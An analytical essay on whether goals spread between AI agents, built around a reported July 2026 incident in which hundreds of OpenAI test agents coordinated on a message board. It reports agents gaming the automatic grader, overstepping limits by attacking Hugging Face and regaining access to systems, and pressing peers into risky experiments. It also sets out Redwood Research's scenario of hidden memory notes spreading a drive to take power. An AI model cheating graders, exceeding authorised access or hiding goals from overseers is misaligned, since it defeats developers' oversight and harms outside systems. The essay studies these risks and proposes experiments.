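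**Weaker conformity.** Henrich suggests that people's conformist bias is generally small, because strong conformity would stop almost anything new from spreading. In the example, the tipping point falls to 24% at D = 0.38, the value that fitted the majority followers in Zürich. At D = 0.2 there is no tipping point, and the payoff advantage can spread the goal from any starting share.

Vaid's network experiments give further reason to doubt that conformity would hold back this goal. Vaid planted one cheat among 256 agents and did not mark any code as accepted. Where honest agents posted no warnings, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem by the end. With D = 0.5 and only a modest payoff advantage, such a rare behaviour should have disappeared. But every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a working cheat was worth far more to these agents than an advantage of 0.2. No agent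 cheated on the second problem, so the first result may not apply to other tasks.

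## Whether goals have spread between AI agents

The agents in the examples above took over goals as readily as answers, because the examples assumed that they would. The worry that real agents could spread goals in this way rests on four premises:

1. Agents take over goals from other agents.
2. They keep these goals long enough to pass them on.
3. The transmission biases act on goals as well as on answers.
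4. The resulting spread outweighs training and human oversight.

Any of these premises can be true while the next is false. An agent might adopt a goal but soon lose it, or keep it without another agent ever adopting it. The "mind virus" experiments give the first premise some laboratory support, but researchers had refined those messages until they spread. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test in one respect, because nobody planned for the agents to influence one another.

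### Seven hundred agents on a message board

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of them joined the attack.

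The attack grew out of a larger effort to mislead the test's automatic grader. One agent sent hundreds of assignments for this effort, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the first agent.

Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Then one agent announced a breakthrough, and participation rose rapidly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

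One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This line supports two accounts of the incident. The impossible task gave the agent a motive before it encountered other agents, but the remark about peers suggests that they changed what it was willing to do.

### Agents already looking for a way to cheat

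On one account, no goal spread. Each agent already had the goal of passing the test, couldn't do so honestly, and found others in the same position. OpenAI's figures support this. In its internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. Anderson likewise thinks that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have helped them justify what they were doing anyway.

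Training had probably encouraged the inclination to cheat. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. One agent, asked to recreate a hidden software library, copied the original and received a reward.

Some of the agents' ideas also seem to have arisen independently. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents apparently invented personal inboxes independently, about five hours apart. The investigators found clear copying later, when an agent inspected another's inbox, reasoned that it would be easier to read than the crowded main board, and made one for itself. But an inbox is a method that an agent can find useful whatever its goal.

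### Agents that worked for the group

On the other account, agents picked up a new aim on the board, that of helping what they called the collective. OpenAI lists messages that made other models deviate from their goal as one of the causes of the incident.

The best evidence comes from agents that risked failing their own task to gain information for the others. Some agents looked for others that had nearly used up their working allowance and pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments. One agent promised to take part because "We should obey collective", then tried to put it off. After another agent urged it to keep its promise, it reasoned that the benefit to many others outweighed its own loss. A second agent agreed to end its run early after others told it to sacrifice itself, even though it still had a very large allowance.

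An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. But these sacrifices may have cost the agents very little, because the volunteers often believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway for having seen an answer improperly. Suppose that an agent has a chance q of passing, that its experiment would lead to n extra passes among the others, and that it values each of those at a fraction w of its own. It should volunteer if

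wn > q.

With q = 0.02 and n = 5, it needs to value another agent's pass at only 0.4% of its own. With q = 0.5, the figure rises to 10%. An agent that is very unlikely to pass could therefore make a sacrifice even if it cared only very slightly about others.

The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment behaved as this rule predicts. Minutes before submitting its answer, it removed its own version of the experiment because the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit. Its original goal still strongly influenced what it did.

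Even if the agents were really concerned for their peers, they may not have learned that concern from them. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, so the board may only have given the models a new place to act on an existing habit. In that case, the messages triggered the aim of helping without transmitting it.

Agents on the board also occasionally restrained one another. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the others to consent or object. Another vetoed the idea, calling it manipulation of a person, and the first agent dropped it. A different agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

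The agents went to great lengths, but their aim throughout was only to get a good test score. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. The coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once the agents it had sent there found nothing connected to the programs they were supposed to exploit.

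This favours the view that agents with a common aim shared their methods. The case that some of them also adopted the aim of helping the group, at least for the rest of the session, is weaker. Neither account is secure, because the investigators had transcripts only from agents that had reached the board and couldn't compare them with agents that had equally impossible tasks but never met another agent. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and noticed that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

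### What set off the rush

The third premise requires more than influence between agents, because the biases predict specific patterns in who follows whom. The rush to join the attack does not fit conformist bias well. When 20% of a population holds a variant, the three-demonstrator model with D = 0.5 predicts a fall to about 15% in the next round. But participation surged after one agent had visibly succeeded and another had reproduced the result.

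That looks more like a response to success. But it doesn't have to be success bias, because an agent that wanted to learn about the grader could judge for itself that the breakthrough was useful. Conformity may have led the last agents to join once most of the others had, which would fit the remark about peers. In either case, the agents were choosing a way to pursue a goal they already had.

The best evidence of a bias in how goals spread is still that harmful causes spread less than others in the mind virus experiments. No experiment has shown that agents prefer to adopt the goals of successful, prestigious or similar agents, or that they adopt the majority's goal more often than its share would predict.

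### How an aim could outlast its session

The July incident provides little evidence for the second premise. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity on the board fell sharply. Nobody observed what any of these agents would have done with a new task.

Methods did survive, as a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its technique for proving who had written a message. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. These agents were taking a test of their own, so their actions can be explained without assuming that they also inherited a goal.

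Long-term memory could give a goal more time to spread. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in 2025, illustrates this with an AI system that in some situations dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. ("Memetic" means that the values pass from one copy of the system to another, as ideas do.) The system usually makes only a harmless gesture, but occasionally it writes a note in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies care more about the issue. Those copies may add notes of their own, until the concern is strong and common enough to motivate an attempt to take power from the developer.

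This is similar to how the chain-letter goal discussed earlier spreads. An agent whose aim requires long-term influence has a reason to recruit later copies of itself, while an agent that aims to write tidy code does not. The memory could be notes, a shared codebase, or regular retraining on recent work.

Tests before release could easily miss such a system. If it writes one of these notes in one session out of 100,000, an audit of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of catching one, but ten million sessions of ordinary use would produce about a hundred. Auditors would also struggle to reproduce a memory that had built up over a long deployment, with each note influencing the next.

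A counterargument is that selection during deployment is weaker and more benign than selection during training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights towards whatever earned a reward. Notes in an agent's memory aren't reinforced in this way, and both users and agents will tend to keep notes that help with the work and discard the rest. But a rare goal doesn't need strong selection to spread if little prevents it. Redwood Research's later article *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) argues that misalignment can in some ways spread more easily in deployment, because a goal that first appears there doesn't have to stay hidden through most of the training and auditing.

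Suppose an aim has a preference of only B = 0.02 in its favour, and 1% of its holders lose it each round. While the aim is rare, its share is multiplied by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 per round, so it doubles in about 71 rounds. Without resets the share would keep growing, but an operator who restored the original memory every 50 rounds would return it to its starting level after a rise of only 63%.

Redwood Research proposes resets of this kind among other countermeasures, such as dividing the memory into separate stores and having a copy of the model without access to the memory monitor the other copies. Developers could also ask the system to look for signs of spread, though a copy that had come to endorse the aim might not report it.

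In 2025, Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. Its 2026 article gives one partial precedent, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This is evidence that a persona can spread through public posts, but the persona would count as an adopted goal only if it included an aim that Grok acted on.

### What training and oversight could have stopped

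The fourth premise assumes that training and oversight work against the spreading goal. In the Hugging Face case, training had helped produce the behaviour by rewarding cheating and unauthorised communication. Oversight also failed for some time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which its staff traced to agents taking the same test and using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

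However, the agents were working without most of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company found that its usual product instructions and software made agents less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside systems during the test. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If these results hold up, the incident is weak evidence about whether a spreading goal could overcome ordinary safeguards. But the results come from OpenAI's own tests, and testing single agents may underestimate how likely an agent is to attack when it has just read messages from hundreds of others already taking part.

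Few developers had considered this kind of spread in their published risk assessments. In its 2026 review, Redwood Research looked at documents from five companies:

| Developer | Document | Spread of misalignment during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos risk report | Discussed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 system card | Not discussed |
| Meta | Muse Spark safety report | Not discussed, though it assesses the overall risk of losing control |
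| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 system card | Not discussed, though it reports related evidence, for example on monitoring |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 model card | Not discussed |

According to Redwood's summary of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was not worried about spread mainly because Mythos was not good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out unnoticed. Redwood largely agreed, but expected this reason to stop applying as models improve. It also objected that Anthropic did not use this discussion in its overall assessment of the risk.

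Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August 2026, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Anderson, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anderson writes that Anthropic acknowledges misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but he thinks it underestimates the chance that many agents will fail in the same way at once. Such failures don't require anything to spread between agents, since a thousand copies of a model can all react badly to the same file without exchanging a message. A developer therefore has to assess the risk of simultaneous failure separately from the risk of spread.

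### Whether groups become more ambitious

Anderson goes further than Redwood and claims that groups of agents acting outside human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. He calls a goal more ambitious if it takes more computing power, intelligence or permissions to achieve. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and says the Hugging Face incident provides "mixed evidence" for the claim.

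An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to form a group by recruiting others, because it is less likely to succeed alone. Anderson points out that the OpenAI agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, which fits this mechanism. He expects that as agents improve, only those with the most ambitious goals will still get stuck. But the July agents got stuck because many of their tasks were impossible. As long as agents receive impossible tasks, groups can also form around modest goals.

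Drift happens within a group. If agents sometimes acquire new goals, the more ambitious goals should spread further, because they give their holders more reason to seek influence. Anderson calls this step more speculative, and acknowledges that the July agents kept to their unambitious goal of getting through the test. He also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals would spread more readily than other goals if their holders tried equally often to spread them.

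A goal that agents try to pass on more often can still spread more slowly if a smaller share of attempts succeeds. Suppose that agents with an ambitious goal try to pass it on in half of their meetings and succeed in 10% of those attempts. They then convert another agent in 5% of meetings. Agents with a modest goal that try in only 10% of meetings but succeed in 60% of those attempts convert another agent in 6%. The resistance to harmful causes in the mind virus experiments suggests that ambitious goals could realistically have a lower success rate.

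Anything that removes some groups, whether monitoring or an unrelated failure, selects for groups whose goals are more persistent. Anderson gives the example of the agents' first message board, which OpenAI unknowingly erased before the agents eventually built another. But the founder of the main July board came up with the idea independently, so the new board doesn't show that a group or its goal had survived.

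A way of communicating may have persisted as a habit stored in the model's weights. OpenAI notes that the July agents ran on a model that had trained while an earlier board existed. Anderson fears that records of such incidents will enter future training data and strengthen the tendency to form groups, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

His final step, from persistent goals to ambitious ones, is the least convincing. Passing a test is a narrow goal, and hundreds of agents pursued it for days. Selection for persistence could just as well produce groups that persistently pursue narrow goals.

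### A test with the peers gone

An experiment could distinguish a shared method from an adopted goal by giving agents a new task after contact ends. In the bug-fixing example, the cost-cutting colleague's notes would contain both a method, such as a cheaper test, and the goal of keeping costs low.

The experimenter would give one group of agents the full notes, a second group only the method, a third only the aim, and a fourth unrelated notes. All of them would fix bugs for a while. Then the experimenter would remove the colleague and its notes, and give every agent a task for which the method is useless, such as checking a long document for errors. Each agent could run a thorough check or one that takes less effort but is likely to miss some errors. The fourth group would show how often agents choose the easier check without any influence from the colleague.

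| What the agent took over | While the colleague is present | New task, colleague gone | Meeting a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the method | Uses the cheaper test | Runs the thorough check | Explains the method if it would help the newcomer |
| A wish to help the colleague | Economises where the colleague benefits | Runs the thorough check | Has no particular reason to mention costs |
| The goal of keeping costs low | Economises wherever it can | Runs the cheap check, at the expense of its task | May urge the newcomer to economise too |

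If 5% of the agents with unrelated notes choose the check that uses fewer resources, compared with 15% of those with the full notes, the experimenter needs about 140 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the choice in a new session, first with the agents' saved memory and then without it, would show whether the goal lasts and whether it depends on that memory. To test the second premise, the experimenter must also measure whether each adopter converts more than one newcomer on average before it loses the goal.

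The same approach could help settle what happened in July. One group of agents would get impossible tasks and a message board, and another would get the same tasks but no way to communicate. If the isolated agents tried to attack outside systems just as often when they had the means, the board would have spread methods but no new inclination to attack. The experimenter could then cut agents off from the board and give them tasks they can solve honestly. An agent that had adopted the goal of helping the group would keep collecting information about the grader, even though it no longer needed any and had nobody to share it with.

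OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, so outside researchers can't repeat the incident exactly. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents, is publicly available, and researchers could run the test on it in a closed environment with imitation systems to attack.
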